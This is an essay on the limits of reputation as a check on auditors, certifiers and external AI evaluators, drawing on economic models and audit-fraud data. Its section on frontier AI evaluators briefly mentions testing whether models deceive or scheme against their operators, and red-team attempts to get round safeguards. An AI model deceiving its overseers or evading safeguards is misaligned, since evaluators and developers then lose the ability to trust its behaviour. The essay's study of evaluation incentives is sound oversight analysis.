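# When gatekeepers' errors stay hidden or untraced: the limits of reputation as a check on auditors, certifiers and AI evaluators

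## How reputation is supposed to keep gatekeepers careful

A gatekeeper is a third party whose approval or report other people rely on when deciding whether to trust a firm, a product or, more recently, an AI model. Auditors, credit rating agencies and product-testing laboratories are gatekeepers, and so are the organisations that test frontier AI models, the most capable systems of their time. Many legal scholars and some judges have held that gatekeepers will be careful even where no law compels them, because they would lose future business or standing if a mistake were exposed. This pressure is called reputational discipline.

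A manufacturer of carbon monoxide alarms pays a laboratory to certify a new model. The humidity chamber is busy, so a technician skips the damp-air test, and the laboratory issues its mark anyway. The alarm's sensor corrodes in damp air. Two winters later a boiler leaks in a rented flat, the alarm stays silent, and two tenants are hospitalised. An investigator takes the alarm apart and reports publicly that the sensor had corroded. She then obtains the laboratory's test file, which contains no humidity result. The local press prints the laboratory's name, several manufacturers take their next models elsewhere, and a chain of shops stops accepting the mark.

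The story has five links:

1. **Error.** The gatekeeper approves something faulty.
2. **Harm.** The fault hurts somebody.
3. **Surfacing.** People outside the gatekeeper learn of the error.
4. **Attribution.** Somebody traces it to the particular gatekeeper whose work let it through.
5. **Withdrawal.** Clients or the public take their trust, and their money, elsewhere.

Reputation makes a laboratory director careful when she foresees this whole sequence, so she hires a second chamber and runs the test. She has less reason to do so if any link looks weak. A boiler may never leak in a flat with a corroded alarm. If one does, the investigator may blame the boiler and never open the alarm, or the manufacturer may have changed its sensor supplier since the test, so that nobody can tell whether the laboratory ever saw the faulty part. The regulator may also recognise only one laboratory, in which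 case manufacturers will complain but return to it. An inspector could substitute for the second link by buying certified alarms off the shelf and retesting them, which could expose the error before anyone was harmed.

### A reputation on loan

Gatekeepers exist because buyers often cannot check what sellers tell them. Barnett's *Intermediaries Revisited* explains the problem with the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will offer only the price of an average car. Owners of better cars then keep them off the market, so average quality and offers keep falling until only the worst cars, the "lemons", are for sale. An inspector whom buyers trust can stop this decline. Barnett reports that in 2009 the American product-safety certifier Underwriters Laboratories tested almost 90,000 products, far more than any shopper could, and allowed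 its mark on 20 billion items.

Gilson and Kraakman (1984), in *The Mechanisms of Market Efficiency*, did much to popularise among lawyers the standard explanation of why investors can trust a gatekeeper. A company that sells shares to the public could build its own reputation for honesty, but that takes time and capital, and a company that goes to the market only once has little to lose afterwards. An investment bank or an audit firm goes back year after year, so it has more to lose. Partnoy, in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, describes a client that lacks a reputation as renting one from such a repeat player. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they did not commit but could have prevented. Partnoy cites that article for the inference that, if markets for reputation work efficiently, gatekeepers should screen out fraud even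 with no prospect of a lawsuit.

John Coffee's book *Gatekeepers* (2006) applies the idea to auditors, lawyers, securities analysts and credit rating agencies. *Gatekeeper Failures* (Fox, 2008) explains that a gatekeeper builds up "reputational capital" by verifying only statements it reasonably believes to be accurate, then pledges that capital each time it vouches for a client. *Why Do Auditors Fail?* (Coffee, 2019) restates the underlying premise that a rational auditor will not risk a reputation built over decades and across many clients for a larger fee from one of them. In a 2002 interview with Multinational Monitor, Coffee had given a rough figure, saying that an old-school auditor would have had to be irrational to risk its reputation for a client that brought in less than one per cent of its revenue.

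Courts have relied on this reasoning. In *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990), the American appeals judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that it would be irrational for accountants to join in a client's fraud. Barnett reports that several federal courts dismissed claims against auditors on that ground when the plaintiffs had no evidence that the auditors actually knew of the fraud. Some scholars went further and argued for cutting back the rules that require companies to disclose information to investors.

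People have doubted the claim for almost as long as it has been made. Partnoy finds it odd that lawyers who do not trust reputation to keep companies honest trust it to keep the companies' gatekeepers honest. A gatekeeper may choose to sacrifice its reputation for profit. In his example, a gatekeeper tells a buyer that securities worth $25 are worth $50. The buyer finds out and discounts everything the gatekeeper says afterwards, but a $5 fee may still be worth taking if the present value of the later fees the gatekeeper expects to lose is less than $5. An employee's interests can also differ from the firm's. A junior banker whose pay depends on this year's bonus has little stake in what investors think of the bank in ten years.

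Coffee himself thinks the balance has shifted. By 2002 he saw auditors using the audit to gain access to the client's management and sell them consulting, which made a single client worth much more than the old one per cent. Barnett's objection concerns the fifth link. Users of an established certifier face costs if they switch, and a newcomer needs years to earn a comparable name, so a dominant certifier can let its quality slip until users are about to leave. He thinks reputation deters gross neglect but leaves room for a good deal of ordinary slackness.

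Most of these objections concern whether the penalty is large enough once the truth comes out. Partnoy also raises a more basic problem. A reputation gains its value when buyers check, after the purchase, whether the seller's assurances were true. If they cannot check, he writes, the reputation argument fails, and sellers have an incentive to "milk" their good names.

### False clearances, false alarms and credence goods

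A gatekeeper can make two kinds of error. A false clearance is a finding that something is sound when it is not, like the mark on the alarm. A false alarm is a finding that something is unsound when it is sound. Neither term implies that the gatekeeper was at fault. Fox's term "gatekeeper failure" is narrower, covering only cases in which the gatekeeper knew that a client's statement was false or misleading, or could have found out with reasonable effort. A diligent laboratory will now and then clear a bad product, while a careless one will often be right by luck, so outsiders who see only results may punish bad luck and miss carelessness.

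The two errors also have very different chances of drawing a complaint. A manufacturer that fails a test for no good reason has its own engineers, its own data and money at stake, and it will protest the same week. A manufacturer that passes a test it should have failed is content, and the people whom the fault will injure do not yet know who they are. A gatekeeper that responds only to complaints will therefore lean towards clearing. (False alarms can stay hidden too. If the manufacturer gives up and scraps the product, nobody ever learns that it was sound.)

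Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, used the term "credence goods" for services that the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them. The term extended an earlier classification by Phillip Nelson, as Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) explain in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Buyers already know what they are getting with an ordinary good such as petrol. They can judge a search good, such as clothes, by inspecting it in the shop, and an experience good, such as wine, by drinking it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) attribute the difficulty of judging credence goods to the expert's superior information. Before the sale, the expert can see what the customer needs and the customer cannot, and this advantage often persists afterwards. After a car repair, for example, the owner can tell that the car runs, but not whether the old part needed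 replacing or whether the mechanic replaced it.

A certificate is much like this. The shopper sees the mark and the working alarm, and both look the same whether or not anyone ran the humidity test. The category is a matter of degree, because some gatekeepers' work is occasionally examined, as when a company collapses and a court or regulator goes through the audit papers. Partnoy's remarks on share offerings illustrate partial visibility. Investors can see within days whether newly issued shares have fallen below the price they paid, and the companies and banks involved work hard to prevent this. Over longer periods, so many things affect a share price, including chance, that investors can seldom show that the original valuation was wrong. If he is right, reputation does discipline underwriters, but only for the part of their work that investors can see.

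Barnett argues that hiring someone to check the checkers moves the lemons problem up a level. If users cannot tell a rigorous certifier from a lax one, the lax one copies the rigorous one's mark at lower cost, and the rigorous one has less reason to keep paying for quality. An accreditor who inspects certifiers can help, but only if someone can judge the accreditor.

### Whose good opinion

So far "reputation" has meant one thing, but a gatekeeper has at least three audiences, and they may want different things from it.

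Paying clients choose the gatekeeper and can drop it, so a reputation for strictness can lose it business. Coffee's account centres on the resulting conflict, in which auditors serve investors but managers hire them. Managers may well prefer a deferential, perfunctory audit, and if they do, audit firms have little to gain by competing on rigour and will compete on cost. Fox explains that investors should instruct auditors but are too scattered to organise, so managers took over that role.

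The people who rely on the verdict (investors, the tenants in the flat) want accuracy, but their power is mostly indirect. If they stop trusting the mark, it becomes worth less to the manufacturer, who may then look for a more credible laboratory. The tenants lack even this influence, because the landlord bought the alarm.

Professional peers are other people who do the same work. Partnoy and Coffee build their arguments around clients and investors, so their accounts make it less clear how much peers add. In principle, peers have an advantage over the other two audiences because they know what a proper test looks like and can judge the method without waiting for an accident. But they can do this only if they see the method. If anyone had shown them the file, the alarm laboratory's rivals would have quickly spotted the missing humidity result.

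### Who tests frontier AI models

An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests a frontier AI model or reviews the developer's safety claims. Four are mentioned often. METR is a non-profit research organisation that measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI systems can complete on their own. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive or scheme against the people who run them. Irregular is a security company that examines what models can do in cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models for several kinds of serious risk. These evaluators publish their own reports, or their findings appear in the documents that developers publish with a new model. They depend on the developer for access to unreleased models.

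Coffee distinguishes a narrow sense of "gatekeeper", someone with a veto, from a broader sense, someone who vouches for another party to an audience that cannot check for itself. External evaluators are gatekeepers in the broader sense, and few of them have a veto.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the work from the clients' side, since the Forum's members are AI developers. It lists three functions, which are confirmation, robustness and supplementation. Confirmation means checking the developer's own evaluation, for instance by re-running a test on which the model scored just below a danger threshold, or by tracing the reasoning from test results to the claim that the model is safe to release. Robustness work tests the same claim with methods the evaluator chooses, including deliberate attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Supplementation means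 providing expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The Forum also concedes that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that without technical standards their results are hard to compare. A developer that loses faith in an evaluator therefore has few alternatives, and outsiders have trouble telling which evaluator is better. The developer also decides when to call in an evaluator and how deep the engagement goes, so even an evaluator that takes no fee depends on the developer's goodwill.

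An evaluator can reach a wrong conclusion about the model, above all by missing a danger, or it can run the test badly. The Forum gives examples of badly run tests that come to light when a second team repeats the work: mistakes in implementation, scoring methods with unnoticed biases, and results that change with small changes in wording or settings. Reading the test plan will not catch faults that arise only when the test is run. Poor containment is another way to run a test badly, as when a test of hacking skill reaches a computer outside the test environment.

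Errors of conduct and errors of verdict often occur together, but not always. In the laboratory, skipping the humidity test was an error of conduct, and passing the alarm was an error of verdict. If the sensor had been sound, the same lapse would have produced a correct certificate. A team can also run a cyber test without mistakes and still miss the danger, because the test measured puzzle-solving and an attacker needs something else.

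A badly run test is also easier to trace than a missed danger, because it leaves logs and settings, and sometimes a damaged machine whose owner wants to know what happened. A missed danger leaves no trace at the time. It may come to light months later, when somebody uses the model for something the evaluator thought it could not do, but by then the developer's safeguards, the user and whoever failed to stop the user will all have played a part in the outcome. It may also never come to light, because nobody tried to use the model that way. An evaluator could therefore have good reason to fear for its reputation over one part of its work and very little over another, so the question of whether reputation keeps evaluators careful should be broken down into which of the five links hold for each kind of work.

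## What formal models predict when errors are hard to see or trace

Economists began building formal models of reputation around 1980, mostly with ordinary sellers in mind. The models apply fairly well to gatekeepers, who also sell something whose quality others cannot see in advance and can save money by doing the work badly. They help to show how much has to go right after the work is done before skimping is no longer profitable.

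Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm would keep its promises about quality if no court could enforce them. Their assumptions strongly favor reputation. Buyers know which firm made which product and share bad experiences at no cost, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them in the next period, and it cannot start again in the same trade under a new name. Even so, firms in their model always cheat when competition has pushed the price down to cost. An honest firm then earns no more than its people and machines could earn elsewhere, so losing its customers does it no harm, while cheating brings one period of profit. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality, which they can verify before they buy.

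The remedy is a price high enough to give the firm a steady profit on honest work, which it stands to lose if it cheats. The firm stays honest as long as the present value of that profit exceeds what it could gain by cheating once. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths earned more than other workers of equal skill because customers had to trust them with precious metal.

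A laboratory that has had to cut its fees to the level of its costs has no profit to lose, so even certain exposure of its errors would not make it more careful. If managers pick the cheapest auditor, as Coffee fears, they also remove the profit that would have made the auditor careful.

### A condition for careful work

The alarm laboratory can save an amount *s* by skipping the humidity test, which adds a chance *e* of a false clearance. A false clearance surfaces with probability *d*. Once it has surfaced, somebody traces it to the laboratory with probability *a*. The news arrives *T* years later, and the director cares less about a distant loss than about a near one: she counts a loss one year away at δ times its size, a loss two years away at δ × δ, and so on. If all of this happens, the laboratory loses *V*, the value of its good name. Skipping the test is then a bad bargain only if

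*s* < *e* × *d* × *a* × δ^*T* × *V*

The right-hand side is the loss the director should expect from skimping. The condition is only an illustration, simpler than anything Klein and Leffler prove. The numbers in this example are arbitrary: the saving is 1, the added chance of a false clearance is 0.2, the good name is worth 100, and δ is 0.9.

| Chance of surfacing (*d*) | Chance of attribution (*a*) | Delay in years (*T*) | Expected loss | Does it exceed the saving of 1? |
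|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 14.6 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 5.6 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 3.2 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.6 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.36 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.14 | No |

Any one of these weaknesses alone still leaves the laboratory with enough reason to run the test. This holds even if only one in ten of its bad certificates surfaces, provided the public hears promptly and nearly always blames the right party. Because the terms multiply, poor surfacing combined with either weak attribution or a long delay makes the expected loss too small to justify testing. Weak attribution and a ten-year delay together leave an expected loss of about 1.3, which is only just enough to justify it. With all three weaknesses, the expected loss falls to about a hundredth of its original level.

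In practice the weaknesses probably occur together. A fault that appears after ten years is harder to trace than one that appears within a month, because the manufacturer has since changed suppliers and the laboratory may have thrown away the file.

The condition also treats skimping as a single act, when it is more likely to become a habit. Savings add up with every test skipped, but a laboratory can lose its reputation only once. If the director skips 100 tests before the first bad alarm comes to light, she has saved 100, while the reputation she stands to lose in a year's time is worth only 90 to her today. The threat of losing it then fails to deter her, even where errors surface and the public traces them nine times in ten. Klein and Leffler address a similar problem, since a cheating firm in their model expands its output while it can still charge the high price. They find that a high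 enough price still deters cheating, so long as the expansion is not enormous. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the extra output must stay below twenty times what the firm would otherwise produce. They think that condition quite reasonable, and it surely is for a product like hamburgers. But in their model everybody knows about the cheating after one period, whereas a gatekeeper whose errors take ten years to surface can skimp for ten years before its reputation suffers.

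### Blame that falls on the careful as well

Even a careful laboratory sometimes clears a bad product and takes the blame. Suppose a laboratory's name is worth 100, skimping saves 1, and the chance of a ruinous scandal is 5 per cent if the laboratory is careful and 6 per cent if it is careless. Skimping then raises the director's expected loss only from 5 to 6. That increase, 1 per cent of *V*, equals the saving before she discounts for delay and is smaller than the saving afterwards.

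An angrier public would not help. If the chances of blame rose to 16 and 15 per cent, the difference would still be one point, and running any laboratory would be a worse business. But if the investigator checks the file for the humidity result instead of merely counting accidents, the blame falls almost entirely on laboratories that skipped the test.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, give a small example that puts this on a firmer footing. A firm that lasts for ever deals with a succession of customers, each of whom appears once and decides whether to trust it. The firm earns 2 in a period if it behaves well towards a trusting customer, 3 if it cheats one, and 1 if it behaves badly and nobody trusts it. Customers never see its conduct. They see only a good or a bad public signal, and the good signal appears with probability *p*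 after good conduct and with a lower probability *q* after bad. For a patient firm, the best average payoff that any stable pattern of play can give is

2 − (1 − *p*) / (*p* − *q*)

as long as 2*p* exceeds 1 + *q*. The paper leaves *p* and *q* as letters, but a few values show what the formula implies. Take the good signal to be a year without scandal, and let a careful firm have such a year 95 per cent of the time. If a careless firm manages it only half the time, the ceiling is 1.89, close to the 2 that the firm could earn if everyone saw its conduct. If the careless firm manages it 80 per cent of the time, the ceiling drops to 1.67. As the careless firm's figure approaches 90 per cent, the ceiling falls to 1, which is what the firm earns when nobody trusts it at all.

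Customers can deter cheating only by withdrawing trust after a bad signal, but careful firms get bad signals too. The closer the rates of bad signals for careful and cheating firms, the more trust customers must withdraw, and the more of that punishment falls on careful firms. Making firms more patient does not solve this problem. In this example, scandal rates of 5% for careful firms and 10% for cheating firms are already too close, and rates of 5% and 6% are much worse.

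### Can a bigger reputation make up for poor detection?

Even when errors are unlikely to surface or be traced to the laboratory, and the delay is ten years, the director would run the test if the value of her reputation, *V*, were about 717 instead of 100. In principle, then, a large enough *V* can make reputation an effective check.

The economist Carl Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper that he published in revised form in 1983, worked out how large the prize has to be. Customers in his model judge a firm by the quality of what it sold last time. A firm with a good name can therefore "milk" it: sell the cheapest permissible product at the high-quality price once, and leave the market. To stop this, the price of good work must exceed its cost by

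*r* × (cost of good work − cost of minimal work)

where *r* is the interest rate over one period. Say a proper safety test costs 100, a perfunctory one costs 60, and *r* is 10 per cent. The price must then be 104. A laboratory that milks its name pockets 104 − 60 = 44 and is finished. One that keeps working properly earns 4 now and 4 in every later period, which at 10 per cent is also worth 44. At any lower price, milking wins.

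A premium of 4 is modest, but it grows quickly as detection gets worse. If customers take ten periods to learn what they bought, Shapiro's formula gives a price of about 164. He also considers quality that customers may never observe, and mentions safety features as hard to judge even after purchase. If γ is the chance that the truth stays hidden in a given period, the interest rate in the formula becomes *r* / (1 − γ). For a test that costs 100 to perform, the price rises to 140 when the truth stays hidden nine times in ten, and to 500 when it stays hidden 99 times in 100.

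A gatekeeper may struggle to find anyone who will pay this premium. Shapiro's buyers both pay the premium and enjoy the quality. A manufacturer who pays for an alarm certificate gets no benefit from the humidity test itself, so he will pay extra for a strict laboratory only if its mark sells more alarms. It will not if shoppers cannot tell a strict mark from a lax one.

A firm also cannot lose more than it has. If the laboratory is worth 300 in all, the fear of ruin is a fear of losing 300, and raising the harm from an accident tenfold adds nothing to it. Even the 300 overstates the matter. Klein and Leffler distinguish between assets that a firm can sell or use elsewhere and those that are worthless outside the business. Owners who close a disgraced laboratory can still sell the building and the humidity chambers, so only the rest gives them a reason to be careful. (That is also why Klein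 and Leffler think that heavy spending on advertising, or on a conspicuous shopfront, can reassure customers. The money is gone if the firm loses its name.)

Shapiro's model also implies that a good reputation becomes more valuable as customers' information gets worse, because the premium has to be larger. An expensive and celebrated name may therefore be a sign that customers can see very little.

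Reducing the temptation to cut quality achieves the same effect at a lower price. Shapiro shows that a higher legal minimum for quality lowers the premium needed to sustain good work, because a firm that exploits its reputation can no longer cut quality as far. If a regulator raised the cost of the worst permitted safety test from 60 to 80, the price needed to sustain good tests would fall from 500 to 300. However, Shapiro notes that a minimum standard removes cheaper products that some buyers would have preferred. That loss matters for products like washing machines, but perhaps less for tests that third parties rely on.

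### Reputations that wear out

Shapiro's customers update their opinion of a firm at the same rate however long they have known it. Cripps and colleagues instead consider customers who learn what kind of firm they are dealing with. Suppose some gatekeepers are incorruptible and always work carefully, while opportunists do so only when it benefits them. The public has only noisy signals to tell them apart. An opportunist can do well for a time by imitating an incorruptible gatekeeper, but Cripps and colleagues prove that the public almost surely finds out in the long run, as long as the opportunist would not choose careful work in a one-off encounter.

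When the public sees only noisy signals of conduct, a long clean record weakens an opportunistic gatekeeper's incentive to keep behaving well. After many good years, the public is nearly convinced that the gatekeeper is trustworthy, and one more signal hardly changes its opinion. A small lapse then does almost no harm to the gatekeeper's reputation, so it allows itself one, and then others, until the accumulated signals reveal that it is an opportunist. If the public could observe conduct directly, the first lapse would expose the gatekeeper, and a permanent reputation would be possible.

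The theorem does not specify how long "the long run" is, and Cripps and colleagues accept Fudenberg and Levine's earlier finding that a sufficiently patient firm can profit greatly from its reputation in the meantime. The theorem also assumes that the public could eventually tell good conduct from bad by counting signals. Prospects are worse when even that is impossible. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, a lecture for graduate students at MIT, describes a model by Simon Board and Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn in which a firm invests in quality and news about that quality arrives at random. If news arrives at the same rate whether quality is high or low, the only possible outcome is that the firm never invests.

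Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2009), in *Reputation for Quality*, also found that a firm's effort depends on whether customers learn about it through its successes or its failures. Gatekeepers mostly become known through failures, because correct certificates don't make the news. When customers learn through failures, a firm with a high reputation has the most to lose and works hardest, while one with a low reputation slackens. In the extreme version that Wolitzky describes, where a failure proves that quality is low, a firm that has had one stops investing for good. This is a reason to worry about disgraced gatekeepers that have little reputation left to protect but stay in business, perhaps because a regulator recognises nobody else.

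Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations last only if new doubts keep arising. Wolitzky presents such a model, by Mailath and Samuelson, in which a competent firm may become inept at any time without its customers noticing. Because customers can never be certain that the firm is still competent, bad results always hurt its reputation, and it may work hard indefinitely if effort costs little enough. Staff turnover and changes of ownership might therefore help a gatekeeper by giving the public a reason to keep watching. However, the model has another stable outcome, in which customers expect no effort, pay accordingly, and get none.

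### When the honest verdict looks bad

Reputation can also make a competent gatekeeper report something false, whereas in the models discussed so far it was at worst too weak to make the gatekeeper careful.

People tend to think well of a source that tells them what they already believe, and a perfectly rational person will do so too. Suppose readers think a new AI model is 90 per cent likely to be safe. They also think its evaluator is equally likely to be excellent, and so always right, or useless, and so no better than a coin toss. If the evaluator reports that the model is safe, readers raise their estimate that it is excellent from 50 to 64 per cent. If it reports danger, they lower that estimate to 17 per cent, because the report is more likely to come from a coin toss than from a real danger. An excellent evaluator that finds a real danger will therefore damage its reputation by reporting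 it.

In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2005) built a model of newspapers around this kind of inference. Newspapers that want a reputation for quality slant their reports towards what their readers expect, even though this can leave everybody worse off. The model predicts less slant when readers later get independent evidence of the truth. The evaluator's case shows why. If the danger later becomes plain to all, readers will put the chance that the evaluator is excellent at 67 per cent after a warning, but at zero after a report of safety. With these numbers, and if readers take reports at face value, honesty is better for the evaluator's reputation only when the chance that the truth will come out is above about 42 per cent.

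That requirement is hardest to meet for warnings. If a developer heeds the warning and withholds the model, the danger may never become apparent, and readers are left with their first impression. Gentzkow and Shapiro also find that competition between independently owned newspapers can reduce slant.

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) goes further and describes a market that reputation destroys. Wolitzky explains the argument with the example of a car mechanic. Each customer's car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Later customers see which repairs he has done but never learn whether they were the right ones. Most mechanics are good and want exactly what the customer wants, but a few are bad and replace every engine.

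Suppose customers will abandon a mechanic after he replaces 100 engines in a row. A good mechanic has, by chance, replaced 99, and the next car needs a new engine too. If he replaces it, he loses his business. If he does a tune-up instead, he wrongs this customer but proves that he is not a bad mechanic. Let a correct repair be worth 1 to him and a wrong one −2, and let him discount each later customer by a factor of 0.9. Replacing the engine gives him 1 now and nothing later. The tune-up gives him −2 now and future work worth 9, for a total of 7, so he does the tune-up.

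Customers know that a mechanic who has replaced 99 engines will do a tune-up whatever the car needs, so they avoid him. But then the ninety-ninth replacement loses a mechanic his customers, so a good mechanic who has replaced 98 is also tempted to do a tune-up when the car needs a new engine. The same reasoning applies at 97, 96 and so on, until nobody hires a mechanic at all. This happens even if bad mechanics are very rare, provided that customers always return to a mechanic who has proved himself good and that the mechanic is patient enough.

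The way reputation distorts a gatekeeper's decisions depends on what people suspect. An evaluator suspected of approving everything can prove its independence by failing something, sound or not. If people suspect it of exaggerating danger to attract attention, it can prove its moderation by clearing something, and its concern for reputation then produces a false clearance instead of preventing one.

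The unravelling occurs only under rather special conditions. Ely and Välimäki show that the loss can be avoided when all the parties have long-run objectives, and in frontier AI the same few developers return to the same few evaluators. In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine found that two features matter most: customers are free to stay away, and every action that would make them want to come carries some risk of looking like the behaviour of a bad type. Companies legally required to have an audit cannot stay away, so statutory auditors should be less exposed. Hiding a mechanic's older repairs from customers does not solve the problem. According to *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, if customers see only recent periods, a long memory still spoils the market, and a short one prevents this only by leaving them too ignorant for reputation to be useful.

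### Shared results and shared names

When the alarm stays silent, the laboratory is one of several parties whose care might have prevented the harm. The manufacturer chose the sensor, the landlord neglected the boiler, and a fitter may have signed it off. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied groups like this, in which outsiders see the joint result but not what each member did. Border explains in his teaching notes on the model, *Moral hazard in teams*, that since only the team's total output is observable, each member's reward can depend only on that total.

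Suppose the four parties share a loss of 100 equally. Each bears 25, so each will take a precaution that costs 20 but not one that costs 30, even if that one would have prevented the whole loss. Adjusting the shares does not solve the problem, because each party would have to bear the full 100 to have the right incentive, and shares of a single loss of 100 cannot add up to 400. Holmstrom proposes bringing in an outsider who can collect more from the team than the loss itself, so that the parties' payments no longer have to add up to the loss.

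Public opinion could restore the incentive in one sense, since blame is not a fixed sum and newspapers can condemn all four parties as if each had acted alone. But, as described earlier, a careful laboratory would then suffer almost as much as a careless one whenever the landlord was negligent. Holmstrom's scheme also assumes members who do not mind risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that it does not generally work for people who do. He found that a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of the members after a bad result, can succeed in more cases than any other scheme whose shares add up to the total, though few evaluators would sign one.

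Sometimes the public cannot tell gatekeepers apart. Klein and Leffler assume that buyers know which firm supplied them. They add in a note that quality declines without this knowledge, because the whole industry shares the loss of sales caused by one firm's bad product. If shoppers cannot distinguish the marks of ten laboratories, a laboratory that causes a scandal bears about a tenth of the trade's losses.

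Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) explains how a group can get stuck with a bad reputation. Outsiders know only a little about each member's past, so they also judge members by the group's record. When that record is bad, a member who behaves well gets little credit for it, so fewer members behave well and the bad reputation persists. Newcomers inherit it, and in Tirole's model the effects of a single bad period can long outlast the members responsible. A shared reputation can also help if it leads members to police one another, but they need to be able to see one another's work.

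### Who pays for the news

The deterrence condition treats the chances of surfacing and attribution as given, but in practice they depend on whether somebody bothers to find out and tell others. Arbel (2019), in *Reputation Failure*, complains that economists usually skip this step: "Sellers sell, buyers buy, and reliable reputational information miraculously emerges."

He argues that information about reputation is a public good. Producing it takes effort, but everyone can later use it without contributing, so people produce too little. It also arrives slowly. People are most inclined to report very good or very bad experiences, so the reports leave out ordinary ones. Some people also distort what they report to flatter themselves or because someone has paid them.

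Arbel's evidence comes from consumer markets, where reporting is about as easy as it can be. Amazon reviews cluster at the extremes, although one would expect most products to be middling. He cites research by de Langhe and colleagues that compared users' ratings with professional test scores from the magazine *Consumer Reports*. The average correlation was only 0.18, and about a third of the correlations were negative. Yet in a survey he also cites, more than two-thirds of people who routinely read reviews thought them generally accurate.

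The problem is likely to be worse with gatekeepers than with keychains and restaurants, which take only a few minutes to review. The investigator who took the alarm apart needed a workshop, legal access to the test file and the willingness to name a laboratory in public. Someone who wants to check an AI evaluation needs expertise, computing power and access to the model. Both would help everyone who relies on the verdict but would probably recover very little of what they spent. A collapse or a death may prompt an inquiry, but a test that was somewhat worse than it should have been seldom does, and Barnett expects most of the slackness in these middling cases.

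Arbel doubts that clever readers can solve the problem, since anyone can extract only so much from a biased and noisy sample. He would rather have the law improve the supply of information, and his proposals include rules against fake reviews and better incentives for people to share what they know.

### Motives that the models leave out

Most of these models assume that people do good work for a narrow range of reasons. Klein and Leffler explicitly assume that managers maximise wealth and place no value on honesty for its own sake. They also rule out enforcement by courts. Carl Shapiro leaves out guarantees because he thinks them imperfect, though not unimportant. His example is a washing machine that the buyer expects to last ten years but that is guaranteed for only one.

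These simplifications isolate the effect of reputation, but they describe many gatekeepers poorly. An engineer may run the humidity test because she would be ashamed not to, and because her colleagues would think less of her if they knew. Some AI evaluators are charities whose staff took the job because they worry about the technology, and missing a danger would trouble them even if nobody found out. Such motives do not depend on surfacing, attribution or delay. They can also matter when they would not be enough alone. In the laboratory's worst case, skipping the test saves 1 and fear for its reputation is worth 0.14, so a conscience worth 0.9 would bring the total to 1.04, enough to get the test done.

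A model cannot establish how common such consciences are or how well they survive commercial pressure. Pride and mission can also mislead, since a person who believes in her work may be slow to doubt its results, and an organisation founded to warn of a danger may be too ready to find it. Nor do pride and mission solve every problem in the models. In Ely and Välimäki's model, the good mechanic does the wrong repair even though he wants what is best for his customers.

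The model of Cripps and colleagues represents conscience as an incorruptible type of gatekeeper, one that would do careful work regardless of incentives. An opportunist's good name has value only because the public thinks the opportunist might be this type. If everyone became sure that no incorruptible gatekeepers existed, the opportunist would have nobody to imitate.

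## What the record of company audits shows about undetected failures

Company audits offer favourable conditions for reputation to work as a check. A listed company publishes accounts every year, an audit firm signs them, and the company usually has to correct any errors in public. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) have good reason to look for mistakes. If bad audits often stay hidden even under these conditions, the problem is probably worse in trades whose work leaves less of a record.

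Auditors are not the main people who catch fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined reported frauds in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Detection relied on a mixture of people, including employees, journalists and industry regulators, rather than on investors, auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. Concern for reputation seemed a weak motive for exposing fraud, except among journalists working on large cases.

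### How much fraud stays hidden

A count of reported frauds does not show how many went unreported. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, got around this problem by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest audit firms. Andersen audited Enron, an energy company whose accounting fraud became a national scandal in late 2001, and the scandal brought down the firm. Andersen had audited about a fifth of America's large listed companies, and all of them had to find another auditor. The new auditors examined these companies' accounts closely because they did not want to take on another Enron. Short sellers and the press also searched the accounts for similar frauds.

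Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, show how the calculation works. The paper's figures imply that about 14.4 per cent of Andersen's former clients had to restate for reasons more serious than clerical error, compared with 4.9 per cent of other companies. Suppose misreporting was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among the former clients. Then about 14.4 per cent of the other companies had also misreported, and ordinary scrutiny caught only 34 per cent of them (4.9 ÷ 14.4).

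The sample contained 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. Dyck and colleagues counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Nobody had foreseen Andersen's fall, so the scrutiny that followed could not have deterred anyone from cheating. Dyck and colleagues repeated the calculation for four kinds of misconduct, and again with various industries left out.

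| Kind of misconduct | Cases | Share normally detected | Share when communications and transport companies are left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor helped to expose | 21 | 29% | 59% |
| Accounting cases that the SEC pursued | 59 | 52% | 66% |
| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% | 36% |
| All securities fraud in shareholder lawsuits | 63 | 47% | 52% |

Their best estimate combines fraud exposed by auditors with restatements, because a suspicious new auditor is most likely to find these. They estimate that 33 per cent of such cases are normally detected, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 24 to 45 per cent. Applying that rate to the lawsuits, they estimate that about one large company in ten commits securities fraud in an average year.

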